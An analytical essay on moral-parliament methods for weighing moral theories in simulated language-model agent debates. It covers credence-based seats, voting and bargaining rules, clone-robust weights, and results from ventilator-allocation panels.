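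Bostrom called the parliament "a kind of metaphor". In a comment reproduced in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he added that he had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which threats to forbid. Twelve years later, Newberry and Ord proposed a specific voting method and compared the parliament with alternative approaches.

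### Probability instead of popularity

If moral questions have right answers, it seems that someone who wants to act rightly should weight each theory by its chance of being right, however few people hold it. Similarly, a doctor who thinks an infection is probably bacterial shouldn't change her mind because most of her patients think it is viral.

When credence is spread over many theories, even the most likely one is probably false, which is a reason not to follow it alone, even if doing so might seem simpler. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) attributes this argument to Bogosian. In the ten-seat example, the designer gives View A more credence than any other view but still thinks there is a 54 per cent chance that it is wrong.

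The main alternative to the parliament is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how good or bad an option is according to a theory. For each option, the person multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend this rule in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* for cases where the calculation is possible, so Ord has co-written papers in favour of both approaches.

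A very unlikely theory can determine the result of the calculation if the stakes under it are high enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human being. Suppose a woman gives this theory 1 per cent credence, and killing a human is equally bad on all her theories. A drive that kills 200 insects then counts as much as two human deaths, so she should probably stop driving because of a theory she is 99 per cent sure is false.

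In a parliament of 100, a theory with 1% credence that condemns driving gets one delegate, however terrible driving is according to that theory. The delegate can spend all its influence on driving but can't get more by claiming that the stakes are higher. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls this principle "Proportional Say" and recommends it when nobody knows how to compare the values of different theories.

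This protection covers only the number of seats. In a simulated debate, the other agents read the insect delegate's speeches, and they might concede to a speaker who keeps describing a massacre.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord use a small example to compare the rules. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She splits her credence between four views. On the three welfare views, only the option that produces the most welfare is permissible.

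| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare matters | 40% | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs matter too, but clams hardly at all | 30% | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Animal Welfare: all animals matter | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |
| No Pork: eating pork is always forbidden | 20% | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
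| Chance that the dish is permissible | | 40% | 50% | 30% |

Kira orders the pork pie if she follows the most likely theory, and the linguine if she picks the dish most likely to be permissible. Neither rule accounts for how wrong a dish would be. On the Human Welfare view, she loses a little pleasure by ordering the curry. On the other three views, ordering the pie either involves serious harm to a pig or breaks a prohibition.

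Newberry and Ord's parliament would have 100 delegates, divided into groups of 40, 30, 10 and 20. They recommend proportional-chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, the delegates can make deals, propose new options, and trade votes on one motion for votes on another. Under majority rule, a group with 51 per cent of the delegates could ignore everyone else. Under proportional chances, the options backed by the other 49 per cent would have a combined 49 per cent chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to offer a compromise.

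Before any deals, the pie has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen. Sixty delegates strongly oppose it, and the ten from Animal Welfare also strongly oppose the linguine. No delegate strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on that.

This verdict seems to need more than one motion. If the parliament is deciding only on dinner, Human Welfare's delegates gain nothing by switching to the curry, which they like least. Vertebrate Welfare's delegates prefer the linguine and would give it up only to get Human Welfare's delegates to switch away from the pie, which those delegates won't do. But if the parliament must also decide how much Kira gives to a hospital, Human Welfare's delegates could give up the pie, which matters little to them, in return for votes on the donation.

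The voting rule can change which dish wins even when the seats stay the same, so a designer who announces only that her seats follow credence leaves much of the result undecided. If the dish with the most votes wins and nobody makes a deal, the result depends on how No Pork's delegates vote, since they accept both the curry and the linguine. If they vote for the curry, the pie wins by 40 votes to 30 for each of the others. If they vote for the linguine, the linguine wins with 50.

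With proportional chances, an option with very little support might win the lottery. Bostrom's solution, which Newberry and Ord adopt, is to have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but then choose the option with the most votes. Unlike an imagined delegate, a language-model agent might discover the trick, because its base model's training data may describe it, and the agent would then have less reason to compromise. The designer could hold a real lottery instead, but few hospitals would accept a ventilator policy chosen that way.

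### One motion or several

Many simulated debates end with a vote on a single question, which is the hardest case for the parliament. A commenter in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion described a case where option A is vastly worse than option B on one theory, but a tiny bit better on another, slightly more probable theory. The second theory has more delegates, and the first has nothing to trade because there is only one decision, so the parliament picks A. That seems a bad result, and maximising expected choiceworthiness would avoid it.

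Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show how much depends on whether the delegates consider decisions together. They replace voting with a formula from bargaining theory. The parliament picks the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …,

where uⱼ(a) is the value of the option according to theory j, dⱼ is the value of what happens if the bargaining fails, and pⱼ is the credence in the theory. Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option that leaves one theory with almost nothing gets a low score.

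In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one but strongly favours giving the money to reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

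| Combined choice | Value on the utilitarian theory | Value on the common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | +10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | +9 | +9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | +10 |

If she takes the decisions separately, the formula requires a coin flip for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the average value is zero on both theories. If she takes them together, the formula selects the second row, which is worth 9 on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence on how decisions are grouped a problem for bargaining, and they tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness.

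Designers should therefore put related questions on the same agenda. A hospital could debate who gets a ventilator, when staff may withdraw one and how families can appeal, so that an agent can concede on one question to win on another. When there is only one question, the commenter suggested taking account of how strongly delegates feel. Agents could do this by scoring each option between 0 and 1, as in the system designed by Ouwerx and colleagues. The cap prevents any theory from dominating the result through enormous scores.

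Voting on options in pairs causes a different problem, because the order of the votes can decide the winner. Newberry and Ord imagine three equally likely theories that rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever option the designer holds back until the final round will win, so she should put all three on one ballot.

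### A parliament that calculates

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets people try different credences and decision rules. Its delegates represent worldviews, which combine a moral theory with attitudes to things like risk. A user who is equally confident in Kantianism and common-sense morality might give each ten delegates. The parliament then divides a budget among charitable projects.

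In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues describe a version for bioethics with six worldviews. These include a Utilitarian, a Libertarian, a Social Engineer who wants to transform health systems for the benefit of future societies, and a Rule of Rescue view that puts people in immediate danger first. Each worldview is a list of weights, mostly between 0 and 1, for how much different benefits count. Rule of Rescue weights benefits to children at 1, adults at 0.4 and elderly people at 0.6. The Libertarian's weights for the same groups are 0.18, 1 and 0.18.

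Each project has a matching list of where its benefits go. In the paper's example, 10 per cent of the benefit of giving hospitals antiviral drugs goes to children, 20 per cent to adults and 70 per cent to the elderly. On age alone, 60 per cent of the drugs' benefit therefore counts under Rule of Rescue, and about 34 per cent under the Libertarian. The tool makes similar calculations for five other considerations, such as whether a project saves lives or improves them.

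Clatterbuck and colleagues gave all six worldviews equal representation and asked the parliament to divide a COVID-19 grant among five projects. The results varied widely with the decision rule:

| Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Everything goes to vaccine research |
| Approval voting (delegates approve every division they find good enough) | The money goes to vaccine research and vaccine outreach, with the approval of only half the delegates |
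| Moral marketplace (each worldview spends its own share) | Each worldview controls a sixth of the budget, and mask mandates get nothing |
| Maximin (make the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible) | The money is spread very evenly |

Vaccine research got all the money under the first rule because the Social Engineer and the Utilitarian favoured it so strongly. That result also depended on assuming that each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports that with diminishing returns, the same rule gave the two vaccine projects together only a slight majority of the money.

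The tool calculates these results from the scores, and its delegates never talk to each other. No delegate can win a vote by repeating itself or give way because it is outnumbered, and the same inputs should give the same result each time. But a delegate also can't object that a project's description leaves something out. The format also suits some theories badly. Many deontologists think certain acts are forbidden whatever good they would do, and Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that simply subtracting points doesn't capture this. An agent in a debate can say that an option is forbidden and explain why.

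### Adjusting credences to the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that credence in a theory can change from one decision to the next. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin. The insulin might save many diabetics, but only if the blockade continues, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will.

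The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Because its utilitarian forecast about the insulin is unreliable, Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 when the robot evaluates that room. This gives 0.06 and 0.4, which they rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87 so that they add up to 1. For the patient's room, where the consequences are clear, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

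Oddly, using different credences for different options can make the robot reject an option that every theory favours. In another version of the case, the two theories are both forms of utilitarianism, and both favour saving the insulin. The insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under the other. After the adjustment, the insulin gets a total of 2.2 and the patient gets 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil regard this as an acceptable statistical effect rather than a fault.

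It looks more like a sign that the correction is in the wrong place. An unreliable forecast is not evidence against utilitarianism. A sensible utilitarian would give the insulin a lower score because the blockade might end. In a simulated debate, the designer can put the doubt about the blockade into every agent's briefing without changing the number of seats. This is also easier, because an agent can't hold a different number of seats when the debate turns from the insulin to the patient.

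### The ten-seat example

The designer's credences in the five views give these seats, with the same rounding method as before:

| View | Share of population | Credence | Quota | Seats | Position on the motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 46% | 4.6 | 5 | For |
| B | 14% | 26% | 2.6 | 3 | For |
| C | 20% | 15% | 1.5 | 1 | Against |
| D | 36% | 4% | 0.4 | 0 | Against |
| E | 18% | 9% | 0.9 | 1 | Against |

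The motion passes by eight votes to two. It got four votes when the views had equal seats and two when seats were in proportion to population. View D, which has the most followers, has no seat.

This is defensible if the designer is deciding what to do with her own money. She thinks there is a 72 per cent chance that A or B is correct, and both support the motion. Under proportional-chances voting, the opponents' two seats would give them a 20 per cent chance of blocking the motion, so A and B would have a reason to offer them an amendment.

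### Whose credence

Most simulated debates are about more than one person's money. If a ministry used this allocation, one designer's opinion of View D would leave more than a third of the population unrepresented. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) warns that a society is unlikely to accept artificial agents that may entirely ignore ethical perspectives in which it has high credence.

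The best reply is that the credences should be those of whoever must answer for the decision, who need not be the designer. For example, each member of a hospital ethics committee could privately write down her credences, and the designer could use the average. If three members give View A 70, 50 and 18 per cent, it gets 46 per cent of the weight. The average hides how much the members disagree, so it is also worth running the debate with each member's own figures.

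Larger organisations have to decide how much each group's opinion counts. The charity evaluator GiveWell had to choose similar weights when it compared the value of preventing deaths at different ages. Rethink Priorities reports that GiveWell put 60 per cent of the weight on its donors' answers, 10 per cent on one employee's figures as a stand-in for the staff, and 30 per cent on the years of life lost, partly as a stand-in for a survey of people like those the charities help.

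A survey of the public can allocate seats differently, because the share of people who support a theory can differ from the credence in it. Szabo and Modgil treat credence as a proxy for that share. Rethink Priorities built a parliament for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey, 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so about two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. Rethink Priorities notes that the survey didn't measure uncertainty within individuals. If every member had been 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism, all of them would have chosen it, and the other theories would have had no delegates.

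Even well-chosen credences don't give anyone the right to impose the result of a debate weighted by them. A minister can use such a debate to work out what she thinks is right, much as she might consult a philosopher. She still needs the authority of her office to act on her conclusion, and people who hold View D can still vote her out.

### False precision

Few people could say whether their credence in View A is 40 or 46 per cent. When Rethink Priorities sought funding to simplify its tool, it acknowledged in *Moral parliament tool extensions for donor advising* that some users may not know how to specify their credences. Its own researchers spent many hours discussing the numbers that define the worldviews and projects, and found it hard to agree on them.

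Equal seats have the same problem, since they amount to a credence of 20 per cent in each view. It is better to check whether the uncertain digits affect the result. The motion needs 60 per cent of the votes. If the designer weights the votes exactly by credence, A and B have 72 per cent, so she could move up to 12 points from them to the other views without changing the result.

Bargaining can make the exact credences matter even less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe two theories that favour opposite options, and a compromise that is 70 per cent as good as the favoured option under each theory. Their formula selects the compromise for any credence in the first theory between 30 and 70 per cent. If the result changes within the range of credences the designer finds reasonable, she should report both results, not just the one from her best guess.

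### Theories too unlikely for a seat

View D lost its seat because 4 per cent of ten seats is less than half a seat. Newberry and Ord would avoid this with a parliament of 100, in which each percentage point of credence gets one delegate, or a larger one if the credences include fractions of a percentage point. Their parliament is imaginary, but somebody has to read a simulated debate, and 100 delegates would make it too long. Thirteen seats would be enough to give View D one.

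The simplest remedy is again one agent for each view with a weighted vote, which gives View D a speaker and 4 per cent of the vote. If the decision is about money, the designer may not need a vote. The Happier Lives Institute has examined the suggestion that a person should divide her resources among moral theories in proportion to her credence in them, and spend each share as that theory recommends. With a budget of $100,000, $4,000 would be spent as View D recommends. This doesn't work for a question such as whether to finish a nuclear plant, because that decision can't be divided into shares.

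### Debates that should change the credences

People often hold a debate to find out which view is right, so allocating seats by what they already believe seems circular. With the seats in the table, View A gets five speeches in every round and View D gets none. The designer is therefore unlikely to learn that she has underestimated View D.

The designer can reasonably start from her existing beliefs, as long as new arguments can change them. A scientist also begins an experiment with an opinion about the likely result, but she should not use that opinion to choose which evidence to collect. Similarly, the designer should give every view a full hearing, revise her credences after reading the transcript, and only then weight the votes.

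Szabo and Modgil describe a similar process on a small scale. Sally's AI assistant suggests holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She leans towards Malaga because the trip has a smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has previously preferred good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She replies that the hotel matters less this time because she will hardly be in it. The exchange makes her credences clearer than a questionnaire at the start would have.

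Suppose the designer hears View D's case and raises her credence in it from 4 to 12 per cent, taking the difference from View A. The seats become 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the motion still passes by seven votes to three. She should raise her credence even that much only if the speech contains a reason she hadn't considered or answers an objection she had thought decisive. Otherwise, a fluent speech from a language model shows only that someone can argue well for the view, which she may have known already.

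## How views are counted: splitting and merging

Every seat rule starts from a finished list of views, as does most formal work on moral uncertainty. Szabo and Modgil, for example, begin with a set of theories and a credence in each. But someone first has to decide whether to list utilitarianism as one view or ten.

Utilitarians disagree about whether to count pleasure or satisfied preferences, whether to judge individual acts or general rules, and whether total or average welfare matters. These three choices alone produce eight versions of utilitarianism. A designer can't look up the right number of views, because philosophers disagree even about what a moral theory is, according to the opening line of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022).

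### Equal seats reward division

With two seats for each of the five views in the ten-seat example, the motion gets four votes and fails. Suppose the designer now notices that View A comes in three variants, all in favour of the motion, and gives each variant two seats. There are 14 seats, and the motion gets eight of them. Eight is a majority of 14, just as six is a majority of ten, so the motion passes. Nobody has changed their mind, and View A has no more followers or credibility than before. (If the motion needs 60 per cent rather than a bare majority, eight of 14 falls just short, but a fourth variant would carry it by ten votes to six.)

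The other side can do the same. If View D also divides into three, the motion gets eight votes out of 18 and fails again. The result then depends on which side divides its views more finely.

This can happen without cheating. Views with a large academic literature have more named variants, and designers draw finer distinctions within the views they know best. Someone with a philosophy degree can probably list five kinds of consequentialism but might struggle to list five schools of Buddhist ethics.

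### Favourite theories

Dividing a theory into versions puts it at a disadvantage if a person follows whichever theory she finds most likely. This rule, which Gustafsson has defended, is known as My Favourite Theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 10 per cent confident in egoism. She finds ten versions of utilitarianism equally plausible, so if each counts as a separate theory, each gets 9 per cent. Egoism is then her favourite theory, and she may have to do something that she is 90 per cent sure is wrong.

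MacAskill and Ord describe a case in which Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which requires it, and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids it. Then she learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism and gives each 30 per cent. Her favourite theory, the one in which she has the most credence, now forbids the killing, although she has learned nothing that bears on whether killing one to save ten is right.

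To prevent this, a defender of the rule needs a way to tell when two theories are really one. In 2014, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the person is sure that the two will never differ on what she should do, and as separate otherwise.

MacAskill and Ord reply that the criterion divides theories far too finely. Their example is Tracy, who is choosing between a larger total benefit, unequally shared, and a slightly smaller one, equally shared. She gives 2 per cent credence to utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98 per cent to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. She isn't sure how much extra weight is right, so she divides the 98 per cent equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism. All of them favour the equal distribution here, but they disagree in some very rare cases, so under the criterion they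 count as 98 theories with 1 per cent each, and utilitarianism wins with 2 per cent.

The objection seems decisive against My Favourite Theory, and the criterion would work no better for allocating equal seats. If each theory got two seats, Tracy's prioritarians would have 196 seats and her utilitarians would have two.

A looser criterion would treat theories as the same view if they agree about the options being voted on. Tracy's 98 versions would then count as one. But in the ten-seat example, Views A and B, which support the motion, would merge, and so would C, D and E, which oppose it. The two merged views would get equal seats, and the vote would be a tie. The same would happen in every yes-or-no debate that has both supporters and opponents.

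### Delegates who vote as individuals

Newberry and Ord think their moral parliament avoids the problem because its delegates can vote as "individuals". If ten varieties of utilitarianism all agree about the choice at hand, their option gets 90 votes whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism as a whole or nine represent each variety.

Splitting a theory into variants that value every outcome identically doesn't change its total votes. It also doesn't change the result of the bargaining formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, which raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence and multiplies the results. The variants' exponents add up to the original theory's credence, so the product is the same.

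Splitting a view can give its side more speeches even when the view's share of the votes stays the same. If each view gets one speech per round, dividing View A into three while keeping its total votes at 46 per cent gives the motion's supporters four speeches out of seven instead of two out of five. This can mislead readers, who tend to mistake repetition for support.

Rounding is another leak. Suppose the designer divides her 46 per cent credence in View A into 19, 14 and 13 per cent and shares out ten seats by the largest-remainder method:

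| View | Credence | Quota | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 19% | 1.9 | 2 |
| A2 | 14% | 1.4 | 1 |
| A3 | 13% | 1.3 | 1 |
| B | 26% | 2.6 | 3 |
| C | 15% | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 4% | 0.4 | 0 |
| E | 9% | 0.9 | 1 |

The three variants have four seats between them, whereas the undivided view had five. The lost seat goes to View C, and the motion passes by seven votes to three instead of eight to two. Splitting a view can also gain it a seat. If View A is split into six equal variants, each has a quota of 0.77, and all six get a seat. Weighted votes avoid both errors, because the variants' weights add up to 46 per cent however the designer splits the view.

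### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle, so he also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way race.

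Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a member of the group wins or, if none does, which outsider wins.

Plurality, the rule used in Tideman's class, fails this test because clones split the vote between them. My Favourite Theory fails for the same reason, since it is in effect a plurality election in which the theories are the candidates and the credences are the votes.

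Other rules fail in the opposite direction. Under the Borda rule, a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three voters prefer X to Y and two prefer Y to X, so X wins three points to two. Now add a copy of Y that everyone ranks just below the original. X gets six points and the original Y gets seven, so adding the copy makes Y win.

The alternative vote passes this test. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices, so Charlotte's 11 votes would have gone to Michelle. The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses to choose among its agents' statements, also passes.

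Exact clones are rare, however. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves that with four or more candidates, removing a near-clone can change the winner under any of the best-known clone-proof rules. But in data from Scottish local elections, experimental mini-juries and figure-skating judges, the more similar two candidates were, the less likely removing one was to change the winner, especially under the clone-proof rules.

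A clone-proof rule would therefore help a designer whose agents keep proposing nearly identical policies. It doesn't help with the three variants of View A, because they are extra voters rather than extra candidates. In an ordinary election, there is no reason to discount voters who agree, since each is a separate person with a claim to a vote, but the designer of a simulated debate can create another voter by copying a file.

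### Weights that resist duplicates

Some recent work in machine learning gives near-copies less weight. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies how developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. A standard method uses those choices to score each answer, but near-duplicate answers can distort the scores.

Robustness to approximate clones requires, roughly, that adding a near-copy of an answer hardly changes any score. More exactly, for any change δ the designer will tolerate, there must be a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ. The copy's score must also be within δ of the original's.

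Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one illustration, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1. Three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third answer and its copy together get 0.42.

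Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance scored highest, but adding near-copies to the data moved those about art to the top. With the weights, adding the near-copies barely changed the scores. The researchers built the data to show the problem, so the test doesn't measure how often it arises in practice.

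Oddly, the copy in the square gets a weight of 0.395 and the original only 0.025, because the copy lies closer to the large empty area. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise this and propose weights that treat near-copies almost equally. Their work is also closer to the problem of allocating seats, because the things they weight act as voters. They have in mind the tests in an AI benchmark, where several similar tests can give one skill too much influence on the total score.

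Their method works like this:

1. Place every view in a space where distance represents difference.
2. Draw a ball of some fixed radius around each view.
3. Let every point inside at least one ball cast one vote, divided equally among all the views whose balls contain it.
4. Give each view a weight equal to its share of these votes.

To try this on the divided View A, suppose for simplicity that the views lie on a line. The three variants of View A are at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other four views are at least 100 units from them and from one another. Each "ball" is then an interval on the line.

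| Radius | Combined weight of A's variants | Weight in favour of the motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43% | 57% |
| 1 | 27% | 45% |
| 10 | 21% | 41% |

At the smallest radius, the balls don't overlap, and the variants count as three separate views. At the largest, they overlap almost completely, and View A has nearly the same 20 per cent as before the split. In between, the variants get some extra weight for being somewhat different, which seems reasonable. The method replaces the question of whether two theories are the same with the question of how similar they are, which is easier to answer sensibly. But it isn't neutral, because the designer can still decide the result by choosing the radius. The motion has a majority in the first row but not in the other two.

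No method can have every attractive property. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that keeping a group's total weight almost unchanged when a near-copy is added can conflict with treating near-copies alike. For example, three views might be very similar, with two of them practically identical. If those two must share the weight that one of them would have had, each gets half as much as the third, despite being nearly the same as it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore let a new copy shift some weight among its close neighbours.

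A simpler method is to sort the views into families, give every family the same weight and divide that weight equally among the family's views. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that such weights can change abruptly, since a small change may move a view to another family. For a debate with five or ten views, the simpler method is probably still the better choice, because readers can see the families and object to them.

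### Distance between moral views

All of these weights require a measure of distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the designer. Procaccia and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. This is risky when agents share a base model, because their speeches may resemble one another even when they express different moral views.

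The designer could also compare verdicts by putting 100 moral cases to each persona and measuring how often each pair disagrees. Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism would almost always agree, as they should. But the result depends on the cases. Utilitarians and deontologists will disagree often on a list of trolley problems and much less on a list about returning borrowed money.

The formula used to measure similarity also affects which pair counts as more similar. Delemazure gives an example in which ten voters rank 100 candidates. Nine voters put two of the candidates side by side, and the tenth puts the other 98 between them. Only 10 per cent of voters separate this pair, but the average gap is 9.8 candidates. A second pair has one candidate between them on four of the ten ballots, so 40 per cent of voters separate them, but the average gap is only 0.4. The first pair is more similar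 by the share of voters who separate them, and the second is more similar by average gap. Two moral theories can be like the first pair, agreeing about nearly everything but strongly opposed on abortion.

A measure based only on verdicts also ignores the reasons behind them. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* discusses "consequentializing", a recipe for building a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as a rival. For example, to match a ban on lying, the theory can say that the worst outcome for any person to bring about is one in which she herself lies. "Deontologizing" does the reverse. If these recipes work, the measure could put a strict Kantian and a consequentialist at distance zero.

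Reasons seem to matter most when allocating speaking time, because a second speaker is useful if she has a different argument. Two views that reach the same verdict for different reasons should both be heard. The designer could have the personas rank statements about the issue, as people do in Q methodology, and treat a high correlation between two rankings as a sign of similarity. The statements would need to include reasons as well as conclusions.

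The designer may not need a measure to allocate votes. If votes are proportional to each view's credence or its share of the population, splitting a view divides its votes without changing their total. Giving every view the same number of votes does require a measure, which is another argument against doing so.

### Merging unlike views

A designer who worries about duplicates can make the opposite mistake and put unlike views under one label. In the ten-seat example, suppose she groups Views C, D and E as "traditional morality" and gives them one place on the list. With two seats per view, the motion now passes by four votes to two. Combining the opponents helps the motion even more than dividing its supporters did, and the 74 per cent of the population who hold the combined views get a third of the seats.

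Merging views can distort the result even when seats are proportional to credence. Kira, who was choosing her dinner, has 80 per cent credence in utilitarianism, split 40, 30 and 10 between three versions that each favour a different dish. If a designer gives all 80 utilitarian delegates the same persona, based on the most likely version, the pork pie gets 80 votes out of 100 instead of 40.

Views that agree on the current ballot can still disagree once the agents start proposing amendments. A Catholic bioethicist and a disability-rights advocate might both oppose a bill on assisted dying. If he thinks that nobody may take an innocent life and she fears that doctors will pressure disabled patients, stronger safeguards might win her vote but not his. A single agent for all opponents of the bill would probably miss this difference.

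Religious and cultural labels carry the greatest risk, because the designer may not know what they cover. One "Islamic Agent" stands for several schools of law, and one Dutch urban planner stands for the whole West. A political party that nominates a single candidate avoids splitting its vote, but as Tideman observes, it also prevents the full electorate from choosing among similar candidates. Similarly, a designer who gives a tradition one persona settles its internal disagreements before the debate starts.

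She can look for such disagreements by drafting a persona for each branch she knows of and privately asking each for its vote and main reasons. If the votes differ, she can divide the tradition's votes among the branches, as Kira would divide her 80 delegates into 40, 30 and 10. If only the reasons differ, the branches need separate speeches but can share a vote. Matching answers are harder to interpret, since a base model with little information about either branch may produce the same reply for both. Members could tell her whether the branches really agree.

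## Whether changing the seats changes the result

Under the three main seat rules, the motion in the ten-seat example gets four, two or eight votes. Those totals assume that every agent votes according to its assigned view, but agents built on language models often don't. They change their positions, and they lean towards some answers regardless of their assigned personas. Finding out whether different seats would change the result therefore requires an experiment.

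### Two panels on ventilators

Zohny's two ventilator debates come close to such an experiment. A group of English hospitals expects 58 patients who need a ventilator but has only 32 machines. Six personas choose between four policies:

1. Give the machines to the patients most likely to survive, reassess everyone every 48 hours, and move a machine to someone else if a patient's chances fall too far.
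2. Rank patients by their chances, and settle a tie for the last machine with a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and health service staff.
3. Allocate each machine once, and withdraw it only if treatment becomes futile.
4. Reassess and reallocate as in policy 1, but give essential workers extra points.

Four personas sat on both panels. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist filled the other two seats on the first panel, and a deontologist and a legal arbiter replaced them on the second.

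| Policy | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reassess and reallocate | 2 votes: nurse, consequentialist | 0 votes |
| 2. Lottery for ties | 4 votes: disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | 4 votes: disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
| 3. Allocate once | 0 votes | 2 votes: virtue ethicist, deontologist |
| 4. Extra points for essential workers | 0 votes | 0 votes |

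The lottery won by four votes to two on both panels, but with a different set of supporters. The paper's abstract reports that four continuing personas changed their final positions, but only three changed their votes. The disability-rights advocate backed the lottery on both panels.

The two new members' votes alone could not have changed the winner. If the four continuing personas had voted as before, the lottery would still have won with three votes, against two for reallocation and one for the single allocation. But three of the four voted differently in the new group.

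The consequentialist is better evidence of the lawyer's influence than the nurse is. The Uehiro Oxford Institute account says that the nurse switched once the legal adviser had spelled out the consequences of withdrawing a ventilator. But the reasons she gave for her vote, as Zohny quotes them, were about the bond with the patient and the danger of removing a machine because a time limit had expired. The consequentialist estimated in the first debate that reallocation would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. In the second, it subtracted the harms of litigation, lost public trust and trauma among staff, and ranked the lottery higher. Zohny points out that the agent did not explain how it had measured these harms.

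Zohny ran each panel only once, with a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random, so some personas might have voted differently if the same panel had been run again. When Jang and colleagues asked agents the same two-option question twice, with no discussion in between, 16 per cent of answers changed with their main model and between 5 and 30 per cent changed across six models.

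If each of the four continuing personas independently had a 16 per cent chance of voting differently on a rerun, three or more would switch about 1 per cent of the time. That rises to 8 per cent of the time if each has a 30 per cent chance of switching, and 31 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. ADEPT's agents had four options and wrote new speeches each time, so their votes may vary more than answers to a repeated survey question. We can't tell how surprising three switches are without reruns.

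The two debates show that a persona file doesn't necessarily determine a vote, and that a new member can bring in a new argument. They can't show that the new members caused the switches. They also can't show that the lottery is robust to changes in membership, because, as Zohny acknowledges, the base model may simply lean towards policies that look fair and uncontroversial.

### Different starts, same finish

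Jang and colleagues repeated their debates and varied the seats much more drastically. The debates began with all six agents on one side of a policy question, three on each side, or all six on the other side. With their main model, GPT-6-sol, these three starting splits led to similar results on six of seven questions. Some debates ended with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start.

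They repeated the test on a few questions with two other models. The table gives the average number of agents, out of six, who supported the first option after three rounds.

| Model and question | All six start for it | Three start for it | None start for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna: childcare support or a better curriculum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini: easier home loans or reserved homes for families | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
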